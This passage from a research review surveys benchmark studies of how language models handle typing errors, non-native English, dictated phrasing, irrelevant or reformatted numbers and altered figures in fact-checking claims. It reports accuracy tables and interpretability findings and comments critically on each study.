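AntIF is in English only, which Luo and colleagues name as a limitation. *DAGGER* (2026) reports similar experiments on mathematics problems in Bangla. Distractors about related entities, such as quantities that belong to somebody else in the story, caused the most trouble, with error rates from 46% to 94%. In AntIF's terms, such quantities combine type interference with number interference, as does the iced tea sold by Patrick's friend. Models specialised in reasoning still lost 14 to 20 points while using about five times as many tokens as standard models.

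The eleven models came out between December 2023 and January 2025, and most are small. Their AntIF scores are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, and there is some evidence that newer models handle distractions in mathematics much better. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested several reasoning models from 2025 with misleading text that a language model had written for each question. On competition problems from AIME 2025, a demanding American mathematics exam, this text lowered the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 93.0% to 90.0%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.7% to 83.2%. Scores fell much further on other tasks. On questions that require facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84% to 33%, although gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77% to 72%. Lee and colleagues also found that prompting made little difference in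 most of their tests, and that fine-tuning on examples with distractors often made a model worse.

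## Typing errors in benchmark questions: Brittlebench and related tests

AntIF's questions contain no misspellings, so evidence on typing errors must come from other tests, whose early results conflicted. Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *PromptRobust* (2023) that changing a few characters in an instruction lowered models' scores by about a fifth on average. Singh, Singh and Vatsal concluded in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (2024) that generative models are quite robust to noisy text, unlike older models such as BERT.

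Zhu and colleagues used attack programs, which try many small edits to a model's input and keep those that lower its score most. Singh and colleagues added artificial errors without searching for harmful ones. A model that copes with 99 misspellings out of 100 will do well on random errors, but an attack program can find the one it gets wrong. Random errors are therefore better for testing how a model handles careless typing, while attack programs better show what a hostile user could do.

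The tasks and models differed as well. Zhu and colleagues altered the instruction, such as a request to classify the sentiment of a review, and used the same damaged instruction for every question in a test. Singh and colleagues damaged the text the model had to process. Part of their evidence came from grammar correction, a task in which errors are expected. The 2023 tests also included early chat models such as Vicuna, whose performance fell far more than GPT-4's.

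### Fifteen ways to change a question

In *Brittlebench*, first released in March 2026, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) apply fifteen perturbations to existing benchmarks. The perturbations are meant to leave the right answer unchanged and are not chosen to hurt a particular model.

| Group | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typing errors; missing common words such as "of"; merged words; split words; spaces around punctuation; runs of extra spaces |
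| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text |
| Additions | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new syntax or free rewording, all by GPT-4o |

The word-level group is garbling noise and includes heavy typing errors. By default, each word and each character has a 50% chance of an error. Real messages are much cleaner, with only about one query in ten containing any misspelling.

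Three experts and GPT-5 compared the original and changed questions for the four riskiest word-level edits to check that the answers were still the same. GPT-5 found that edits had removed crucial information in only 5 of 2,400 cases, for instance by splitting "greater than". But the judges saw the original beside the changed version, which makes a garbled word much easier to read. Their verdict shows that the answer key still applies, but it is weaker evidence that someone who saw only the changed version could work out the answer.

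The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic puzzles) and GPQA. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points, averaged over the six. For each group, it shows only the perturbation that lowered accuracy the most.

| Model | Released | Clean accuracy (%) | Typing errors | Worst word-level | Worst padding | Worst addition | Worst paraphrase |
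|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Aug 2025 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Apr 2025 | 81.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Apr 2025 | 78.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Apr 2025 | 75.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2024 | 66.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
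| Llama-3.1-70B | Jul 2024 | 64.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Typing errors lowered every model's score by 4 to 9 points. The largest loss in the table was 21.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B when its prompts began and ended with five quotation marks. The figure of about 21% in the paper's abstract comes from this result, so it doesn't measure the effect of spelling errors. Paraphrased questions did almost no harm to models other than GPT-5, perhaps because GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, tidies a question as it rewords it.

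Claude Opus 4.5 lost less to typing errors than any other model. Runs of extra spaces lowered its score most, by 6.5 points, but lowered Qwen3-32B's by only 1.5. Judged by each model's worst word-level edit, Claude lost less than Qwen3-32B (6.5 points against 7.5), but it lost slightly more on average across all six edits (3.2 against 2.5). Which of the two is more robust therefore depends on the measure. With only six benchmarks, the uncertainty is large. Resampling them gives a 95% range of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude's worst word-level drop.

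Some of Claude's drop in accuracy may come from answers that the program could not extract, rather than from wrong answers. In a separate analysis of typing errors, missing words and extra spaces, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where this happened. They also pooled all questions, which gives the large MMLU benchmark more weight. In this analysis, Claude's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, a drop of 2.8 points, compared with an average drop of 5.1 points for the same three edits in the main results. On MMLU alone, typing errors lowered its accuracy by about 2 points.

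GPT-5's results look odd for a different reason. Ten edits with little in common, from spaces around punctuation to a fluent paraphrase, each lowered its score by between 3.6 and 5.7 points. Such similar drops suggest that something other than the edits differed between those runs and the run on the unedited questions. If so, the typing errors may have lowered GPT-5's score by about 5 points instead of 9. The model also ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so neither figure reflects its best performance.

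Typing errors lowered the scores of both GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B by 9.3 points, but Llama lost a larger share of its correct answers, more than a fifth compared with an eighth for GPT-5. Llama also started much closer to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so its score had less room to fall.

#### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score for each model. They record whether the model got each question right under each perturbation, then split the variance of these results into differences between questions, because some are harder than others, and differences between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between versions.

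Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly in every version and each of the others correctly in half of its versions. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance within a question is 0 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, so the average is 0.125. The score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

The score was about a half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each version ran only once, so the score includes run-to-run changes and overstates the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the score also depends on the mix of perturbations, so it is useful only for comparing models within Brittlebench.

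A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This matters when choosing a model, because a lead of a point or two on a clean benchmark may disappear on ordinary messages.

#### Code that copies the noise

On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, word-level edits reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had often interpreted the task correctly, but they copied the errors into their programs. When a prompt split the word "number", for example, the program contained "numbe r", which Python cannot run.

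This near-total failure depends on which parts of the question the edits may change. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) garbled only the English description of each HumanEval task and left the function's name and examples intact. The most damaging of their typing errors lowered the average score of five open models by only 2.5 points. Their errors were also lighter and their models smaller, but protecting the code probably explains most of the difference. A misspelled variable name is likely to do more harm than a misspelled comment, because the model can't always distinguish a typing error from a deliberate spelling.

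### How many errors a model tolerates

Hu and colleagues varied the amount of noise to see where accuracy begins to fall. They imitated slips on a standard English keyboard, such as hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two letters or missing a space, and left numbers unchanged. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error, then fell further as errors increased. With an error in every word, models lost 30 to 40 points on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Errors did more damage when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one edit in each of 50%, since a reader can usually guess a word with one wrong letter but not one with three.

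The effect also depended on the type of typing error. At the default noise level, neighbouring-key errors lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 4.2 points across the five models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Swapped letters lowered it by 1.9 points and missed spaces by 1.0. These last two drops are hard to distinguish from no effect, because 7.5% of the results changed when Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, even though the models always chose their most likely next token.

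Larger and newer models also tolerate light noise. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on MMLU with typing errors at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. They made the errors with the generator whose output people had rated for naturalness in seven languages. They also rewrote the questions in the style of beginners in English, with a version for each of eight first languages. The table gives accuracy drops in points, with the non-native versions averaged over the eight languages.

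| Model | Released | Clean accuracy (%) | Errors at 10% | Errors at 40% | Errors at 70% | Non-native English | Non-native, errors at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 85.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 15.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 83.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sep 2024 | 69.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Apr 2024 | 69.2 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 20.6 | 27.0 |

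At the 10% rate, which is closest to real typing, three of the four models lost 2 points or less. Even at 70%, GPT-5.2 lost about 5 points.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger losses from far fewer errors. When 5% of the words in MMLU questions each contained one error, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini (2024) from 82.1% to 74.9%, and the small reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano (2025) from 91.3% to 86.5%. Further errors had comparatively little effect. GPT-4o mini still scored 68.8% with errors in 75% of words, so more than half of that loss had already occurred at 5%.

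Memorisation could produce this pattern. If a model recognises a question from its training text, the first small change may break that recognition, and later changes would then do little further harm. Suresh and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models had already seen. Hu and colleagues' results are also consistent with memorisation. Their six kinds of typing error lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.9 on GSM1k, a newly written set of similar problems. However, that difference is small compared with the variation between models, and memorisation is unlikely to explain all of a 16-point drop. The code that added the errors may also have changed something else about the prompts, such as their layout. Until someone reproduces the 5% result, it is a poor basis for predicting the effect of one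 misspelled word.

Typing errors do more damage on tasks without answer options. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about form, typing errors at the 70% rate lowered GPT-5.2's score from 78.4% to 52.9%, five times its loss on MMLU at the same rate. Multiple-choice options help a model guess what a garbled question is about, but IFEval has nothing similar to help it work out a garbled instruction to use a certain word or length.

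### Typing errors in non-native English

In Liu and colleagues' tests, beginner-style English lowered MMLU scores much more than typing errors did. GPT-5.2's score fell by 15.3 points, three times its drop with the heaviest typing errors. The drop was smallest when the English imitated French speakers (12.0 points) and largest when it imitated Arabic speakers (16.9). Some of this loss may come from changes to the questions themselves rather than from garbling, because rewriting a university-level question in a beginner's vocabulary can remove a technical term on which the answer depends.

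Many people who write non-native English also mistype, so Liu and colleagues asked whether the accuracy losses from the two add up. They report that the combined loss is usually smaller than the sum of the separate losses, but their accuracy figures clearly support this for only one model. GPT-5.2's separate losses add up to 20.2 points, and its combined loss was 19.7. The paper reports a difference of about 11 points for this model, which its own accuracy figures don't support. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5-7B, the combined loss is between 1 and 2 points smaller than the sum.

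The exception is Llama-3-8B, whose losses from each kind of noise alone add up to 39.7 points, while its loss from the combined noise is 27.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that the damage saturates, so that after enough of one kind of noise, more noise adds little. However, the clean score behind this result may be wrong. It is identical to Qwen2.5-7B's, and it implies that the mildest typing errors lower Llama's score by 10.5 points in standard English but only about 1 in non-native English. If the true clean score were ten points lower, Llama would behave like the others. Suresh and colleagues did see a similarly sharp drop in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, which supports saturation.

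On GSM8K, too, the combined loss was close to the sum of the separate losses from non-native English and typing errors. A developer whose users write non-native English should therefore expect typing errors to lower accuracy by about as much as they do alone.

### Speaking instead of typing

Dictation avoids typing errors but introduces other kinds of noise. Hu and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite questions as people might speak them, with hesitations and false starts. The test used no real speech or transcription software, so it leaves out misheard words. The casual style lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points and the prepared-talk style by 2.6, compared with 4.2 for the neighbouring-key errors.

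Adding hesitations such as "um" to a written question hurt performance somewhat, but deleting them from the casual version did not improve it. The casual version was still one long run of clauses joined by commas, and this structure seems to be what made the questions harder.

The largest losses came when a language model rewrote the question, as some dictation tools do to tidy what the user said. When the rewriter compressed the question into textbook language, GSM8K accuracy fell by 26.3 points. Compression can drop a condition or a quantity, which turns garbling noise into altering noise. Across all six benchmarks, it reduced accuracy by 24.1% of its original value, but by 14.9% on questions whose meaning a language model judged unchanged. So changes to the question caused a substantial part of the loss, and a stronger rewriter might avoid some of it.

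Speaking rather than typing made no difference on multiple-choice questions. In arithmetic and programming, where the model has to construct its answer, speech lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than typing did.

### French: small losses and misplaced confidence

Accuracy depends only on the answer a model chooses. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also measured how noise affects the probability a model gives each option. They tested three Qwen3 and three Gemma 3 models, all released in 2025, on seven kinds of French task. Each question had a version with light noise and one with heavy noise, which kept all the errors of the light version. Keyboard errors and missing accents affected 5% of words in the light version and 10% in the heavy one, while missing apostrophes affected 2.5% and 5%.

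With heavy noise, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Keyboard errors did the most harm, costing between 0.9 and 4.0 points. French speakers who leave out accents and apostrophes, as many do in casual writing, lose very little. (Software that restores the missing marks recovers part of that.)

Yu and colleagues judged the probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. It adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If a model gives three options 70%, 20% and 10% and the first is right, the score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If the third is right, it is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9² = 1.34. They also used the negative log-likelihood, which depends only on the probability of the right option and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

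Both measures worsened for all six models as the noise increased, and larger models had less of an advantage on them than on accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B (0.7 points against 1.3), but its negative log-likelihood rose more (0.023 against 0.018). A larger model may keep choosing the right answer while becoming less sure of it.

Noise can also make a model's stated confidence misleading. When Qwen3-14B gave its chosen answer a probability between 40% and 50%, it was right 50.9% of the time on clean questions but only 33.6% of the time under heavy noise. Its average confidence in these answers was about 46% in both cases. The usual measure of such mismatches, which averages over all confidence levels, barely changed. A service that passes low-confidence questions to a human should therefore set its confidence threshold using noisy questions.

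Most of the answers that changed from right to wrong were ones where the model had only slightly favoured its first choice over its second. AntIF's unstable questions were similarly vulnerable to added noise. In both cases, a small disturbance of any kind is enough to change a close decision.

### Korean: errors inside a syllable

Korean typing allows a kind of error that English lacks. The writing system groups letters into square blocks, one for each syllable, but people type the letters one at a time, so a typing error can change part of a block. Dropping the last letter of "gam" in "gamgi" (a cold) gives "gagi", which a reader could take for "going". Typing the letters in the wrong order can break the block apart and leave loose letters on the screen.

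Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added five kinds of typing error to 35,030 questions from Korean exams, at rates from 5% to 25% of syllables. They tested four small models from 2024 and 2025. At the highest rate, accuracy fell by up to 10.0 points for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean and English model from LG, and up to 7.0 for Qwen3-4B. Neither training mainly on Korean nor larger size made the models robust. The 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE lost more accuracy than the 2.4-billion-parameter version when letters were swapped.

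On average over the five rates, swapped letters lowered the larger EXAONE model's score by 5.8 points, dropped final letters by 3.9, wrong letters by 3.5 and missing spaces by only 0.3. In a collection of real Korean typing mistakes, missing spaces are the most common keyboard error, at 43.5%, while swapped letters make up 3.9%. Everyday Korean typing should therefore lower scores by much less than the worst figures.

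Lee and Lee also ran the questions through Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a 2026 model, and Qwen3-235B. Errors inside syllables again lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the newest model in any of these six studies, and none of them includes a model from the second half of 2026.

### Why a misspelling disturbs a model

The damage begins when the tokenizer breaks a misspelled word into unfamiliar fragments. Hu and colleagues measured the share of a question's original tokens that survived each of 18 changes. This share predicted the loss of accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79, while the number of new tokens predicted little. Adding material beside an intact word does much less harm than breaking the word.

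Token loss can't be the whole explanation for the lower scores. Swapping two letters usually breaks a token just as replacing one does, but with 15.7% of characters changed in each case, replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered scores by 2.4. After a swap, the model can still use all the letters of the word.

The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them through a series of layers that combine them with those of the surrounding tokens. To see how misspellings affect activations, Suresh and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents these activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features match a recognisable concept. A few features are enough to describe activations that resemble those from ordinary text, but unusual activations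 need more features or fit badly.

Suresh and colleagues began with a tiny model they had trained only on simple, correctly spelled children's stories. It read text letter by letter, so a misspelling could not change how words split into tokens. Even so, misspelling every word activated nearly 30% more features in the sixth of its eight layers. Unfamiliar letter sequences are apparently enough to disturb the activations, and in an ordinary model the changed tokens add to the disturbance.

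In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of extra features in the nineteenth of 32 layers rose with the share of misspelled words, as accuracy on MMLU fell. Suresh and colleagues call these features spurious and suggest that they distract the model. The two trends occur together, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. A sparse autoencoder can also need extra features simply because it has seen few misspellings itself. That is a serious worry for the tiny model, whose autoencoder saw only clean stories. It matters less for Llama, whose autoencoder learned from a million real chatbot conversations, typing errors included. (Suresh and colleagues went on to use such features to guide fine-tuning.)

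Lee and Lee's Korean study gives independent evidence that misspellings have a distinct effect on a model's activations. It compared activations at the last token of clean and misspelled questions. Misspellings shifted the activations in a consistent direction, whether or not the model answered correctly, and this direction differed from the one that separates right from wrong answers on clean questions. A simple classifier using the activations could recognise kinds of error it had not been trained on. Given one clean and one misspelled question, it would rank the misspelled one as more suspicious at least 90% of the time on average.

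Errors that shift the model's activations more don't always lower its accuracy more. Missing spaces barely affected either, as one would expect. But dropping a syllable's final letter shifted the activations less than any other error inside a syllable, and still lowered accuracy about as much as hitting a wrong key. Dropping the letter always leaves another valid syllable, so the model gets a normal-looking word with the wrong meaning and little sign that anything needs correcting.

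Models must repair much of this disturbance, since most answers survive it, but none of these studies observed the repair directly. The closest evidence is that the gap between activations for clean and misspelled questions was widest at the ninth or tenth layer in three of Lee and Lee's models and at the eighteenth in Qwen3-4B, and narrower in later layers. Those later layers may be recovering the intended words, or they may just be selecting an answer, which would make the activations more alike without repairing anything.

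### What reasoning repairs

A model that reasons in writing has another chance to recover, because it can write out what the question must have meant. Hu and colleagues tested this with 164 arithmetic problems on Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning mode users can turn on or off. Without reasoning, randomly replaced letters lowered its score by 7.3 points and neighbouring-key errors by 6.8. With reasoning, the losses were zero and 1.8. Reasoning reduced the loss from casual speech only from 6.4 points to 5.5, and the loss from compressed questions grew from 27.0 points to 33.5.

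Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps where the original tokens survive. But replacing letters destroys tokens, and reasoning still recovered the whole loss. It seems more likely that reasoning helps where the information survives. A model can work out a misspelled word from its context, but reasoning can't recover a condition that the rewriter left out.

Step-by-step reasoning helped less in other tests. When Romanou and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to think step by step, its drop under word-level noise shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4. A judge model also rated the reasoning slightly worse on noisy questions. In Korean, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of all four models on misspelled questions, but usually by no more than on clean ones. A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model from SK Telecom, gained 7.6 points on clean questions and about 6 on those with errors inside syllables,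 so it became no more robust to errors.

Reasoning also takes time and costs money, so Lee and Lee used their classifier to request it only for questions that looked misspelled. This kept most of the gain on errors inside syllables and produced about 37% less text than reasoning about every question. The classifier needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide. Merely warning the models that a question might contain typing errors changed accuracy on the exam questions by little more than a point in either direction. On a set of Korean mathematics problems, the same warning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 14 to 18 points.

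## Numbers that are added, rewritten or changed

Hu and colleagues added typing errors to questions but did not change the numbers, so noise in numbers needs separate tests. "Number perturbation" can mean adding a number, rewriting one or changing its value. An example problem is "A school orders 6 boxes of pencils with 12 in each box. How many pencils is that?" The answer is 72.

Suppose a maths problem asks how many items a school receives if it orders 6 boxes of 12. The answer is 72, and it stays 72 if a tester adds an irrelevant number, such as "The school has 340 pupils", or writes "six boxes" instead of "6 boxes". If the tester changes the order to 8 boxes, the answer becomes 96. A model that always answered 72 would pass the first two tests and fail the third, so a score for robustness to numbers means little without a description of the test.

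### Irrelevant numbers

AntIF's irrelevant numbers lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on average, but they came in sentences about people and things closely related to the problem. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of numbers from that of extra text by inserting unrelated sentences into GSM8K's word problems. They took sentences without numbers from a list of 20 general statements and sentences with numbers from other GSM8K problems. The amount rose in five steps, from one sentence to twice as many as the problem contained. The table gives accuracy drops in points for seven of the thirteen models at the lowest and highest steps.

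| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | One sentence, no numbers | One sentence, numbers | Most sentences, no numbers | Most sentences, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9 | 4.1 | 11.5 | 17.4 | 31.8 |
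| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 51.6 |

Sentences with numbers lowered the scores of all thirteen models more than number-free sentences did, at every step. The contrast is clearest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which lost almost nothing when one number-free sentence was added and nearly 10 points when the sentence had numbers. The commercial models lost about 2 points with a single sentence containing numbers, and no more than about 4 at the highest step. On the much harder AIME 2025 problems, the most intense noise lowered o3's score from 88.7% to 80.7% with numbers and to 84.7% without them. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between those two scores amounts to about one problem.

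As in AntIF, the most likely explanation is that a stray number can enter the calculation. School word problems also rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so a model trained on many of them may have learned to use every number in the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made this mistake on a problem about the cost of pastries. The inserted sentence gave the price of planting a tree as $90. The model correctly calculated the cost of the pastries as $694, then added the $90 and answered $784.

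Not all the published examples fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues print nine wrong answers in an appendix, and a stray figure enters the calculation in only two of them. Five look like ordinary mistakes. In one of these, o3 counted the years from age 23 to age 34 as twelve instead of eleven, an error unrelated to the added text. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake to Qwen's. It correctly ignored a sentence about a traffic jam, but also ignored a computer restart that was part of the problem.

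The ninth example is a faulty question. The original problem says that Rosie runs for three hours, that "after that, she runs 5 miles per hour", and asks how far she can run in seven hours. The inserted sentence, "Jennie is helping at her mom's office", comes just before "after that". Gemini 2.5 Flash took "she" to mean Jennie and gave Jennie's distance, a fair reading of the new text. The inserted sentence contains no number, although it appears among the examples of noise with numbers. Unlike most general statements, sentences taken from other word problems introduce people and pronouns. Some of the damage the study attributes to numbers may therefore come from confusion about who is doing what. A cleaner test would use each sentence with and without its number.

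Even so, ordinary mistakes and a few faulty questions can hardly explain a gap as large as Qwen's. Added numbers may also do harm indirectly, by making the model more likely to make mistakes with the relevant figures. Lee and colleagues added irrelevant text to simple sums and measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes. When the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered wrongly, it had given the irrelevant text far more attention than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with distraction but doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors. *BanglaMATH* (2025), like *DAGGER*, tested school problems in Bangla. Adding two irrelevant sentences with one number each lowered the accuracy of both models tested by about 20%.

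Sun and colleagues suspect that memorisation is also involved. They tested this by deleting the final sentence of each problem, which normally contains the question. The models still gave the original answer 20 to 37% of the time. However, the remaining facts often suggest only one question, which weakens the evidence for memorisation. In one problem, the remaining facts are that James runs three sprints three times a week and that each sprint is 60 metres. Most people would work out that he runs 540 metres a week without having seen the problem before. Deleting the question from newly written problems would show how much of the score comes from such guesses.

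### The same number in another form

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) pairs 677 GSM8K problems with versions that have the same meaning. In 336 pairs, the new version changes the format of numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars" or from "60%" to "60 percent". In the other 341, it gives the characters new names. The paper counts flips, which are problems that a model solved in the original version but got wrong in the new one.

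| Model | Flips after a change of number format (%) | Flips after a change of names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.8 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 18.2 |

These rates are surprisingly high for such small edits, and Mistral-7B's is hard to reconcile with other results. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs (212 out of 336 for Mistral-7B), so they are shares of all pairs, including those the model never solved. Mistral-7B must therefore have solved at least 63% of the original problems, but in AntIF a Mistral-7B model solved only 43% of clean problems from the same benchmark. The prompt or model version may have differed, or the count may include other changes, such as one wrong answer replacing another. Han and colleagues don't report accuracy on the two versions or how many wrong answers became right, so the size of the effect is uncertain.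 The ranking is more secure, since number format did more damage than names in all three models.

#### What happens inside the models

Han and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the two versions of a problem begin to produce different results. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at each layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the leading token first differed at layer 9.1 on average for flipped pairs and at layer 11.6 for the rest. The other two models also diverged about two layers earlier on flipped pairs.

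How early a pair diverges is a poor predictor of whether it flips, though. Given one flipped pair and one stable pair, choosing the one that diverged earlier would identify the flipped pair only 54 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. How much the difference grows across the layers is a somewhat better predictor in two of the models. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the two versions was about 1.7 times as large for flipped pairs as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. The model apparently reduces the effect of new wording in most problems and amplifies it in those it then gets wrong.

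To test whether the failures arise in one part of the model, the researchers took 60 flipped problems per model. They copied activations from the run on the original version into the run on the new version, one layer at a time, at the tokens that differed. This restored the right answer to 43 problems for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that failures are localised in Llama and spread out in the other two models.

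A second experiment makes the result for Qwen harder to interpret. The researchers switched off one component of a layer at a time, which restored the right answer on 29 of the 60 Qwen problems for one type of component and on 24 for the other. Removing part of the model thus repaired many failures that correct activations could not. Perhaps the model was so close to the right answer on many of these problems that almost any large disturbance could restore it, as with the unstable questions in AntIF and the close decisions in French.

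Attempts at repair had little success even in Llama, where the best method added a fixed correction to the model's activations and recovered 27 of 222 flipped problems (12%). The study is therefore more useful as evidence that small models depend on surface form than as a guide to fixing them.

### Changed figures in factual claims

In fact-checking, a changed figure should change the verdict. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave models a claim and a passage of evidence and asked whether the claim was true or false. The 260 true and 604 false claims came from real fact-checks. Aarnes and Setty altered the figures in the claims in six ways, which they call probes, and left the evidence unchanged. Three of the probes have a second version that keeps the claim true.

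| Probe | Original figure | Version that stays true | Version that becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | twelve | fifteen |
| Approximation | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
| Random replacement | 100,000 | – | 423,823 |
| Negative number | 4% | – | -4% |
| Masking | 100,000 | – | ####### |

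The originally true claims are more informative, because a false claim stays false however its numbers are altered, and a model can judge it correctly without reading them. The next table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on originally true claims for six of the eleven main model settings, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Unaltered | Words, still true | Words, now false | Range, still true | Range, now false | Negative | Masked |
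|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 68.5 | 70.2 | 82.4 | 62.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 86.0 | 85.0 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 87.6 | 34.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 93.0 | 56.8 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 82.7 | 79.8 | 83.6 | 43.9 | 93.1 | 54.9 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 55.3 | 91.5 | 47.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 | 73.4 | 92.0 | 33.3 | 19.7 |

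Random replacements were easy. Five of these six models rejected between 88 and 97% of them, and GPT-4o mini rejected 79%.

Models that tend to answer "false" get inflated scores in the columns for false versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 93% of the wrong ranges, the best result in the table, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones. If the two range columns count equally, Gemini comes last of the six with an average of 68.5%, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 lead with about 83%. Averaging the columns for numbers in words the same way narrows the gap between the best and worst models from 30 points to 7. Writing a correct figure in words did little harm to any of the six. This is another reason to be cautious about the flip rates that Han and colleagues report, although most of the six models are much larger than the ones they tested.

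Some of the errors on numbers written in words may have occurred because the models tolerated small differences. Aarnes and Setty's program made these claims false by raising the figure 10%. One claim put federal aid at $330,000 per reported COVID-19 case when the evidence gave $300,000, and Gemini treated the difference as minor. A fact-checker might also accept a politician's figure that was 10% off, but a pharmacist could not accept an error of that size.

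#### Masked and negative numbers

Masking produced the worst scores by far, with no model above 26%. Most models gave masked claims almost the same verdicts as the originals. GPT-4o, for instance, rejected 20.0% of the unaltered true claims and 19.2% of the masked ones. This happened because, in the reasoning that Aarnes and Setty examined, the models treated the row of # signs as a blank, found the missing figure in the evidence and judged the completed claim.

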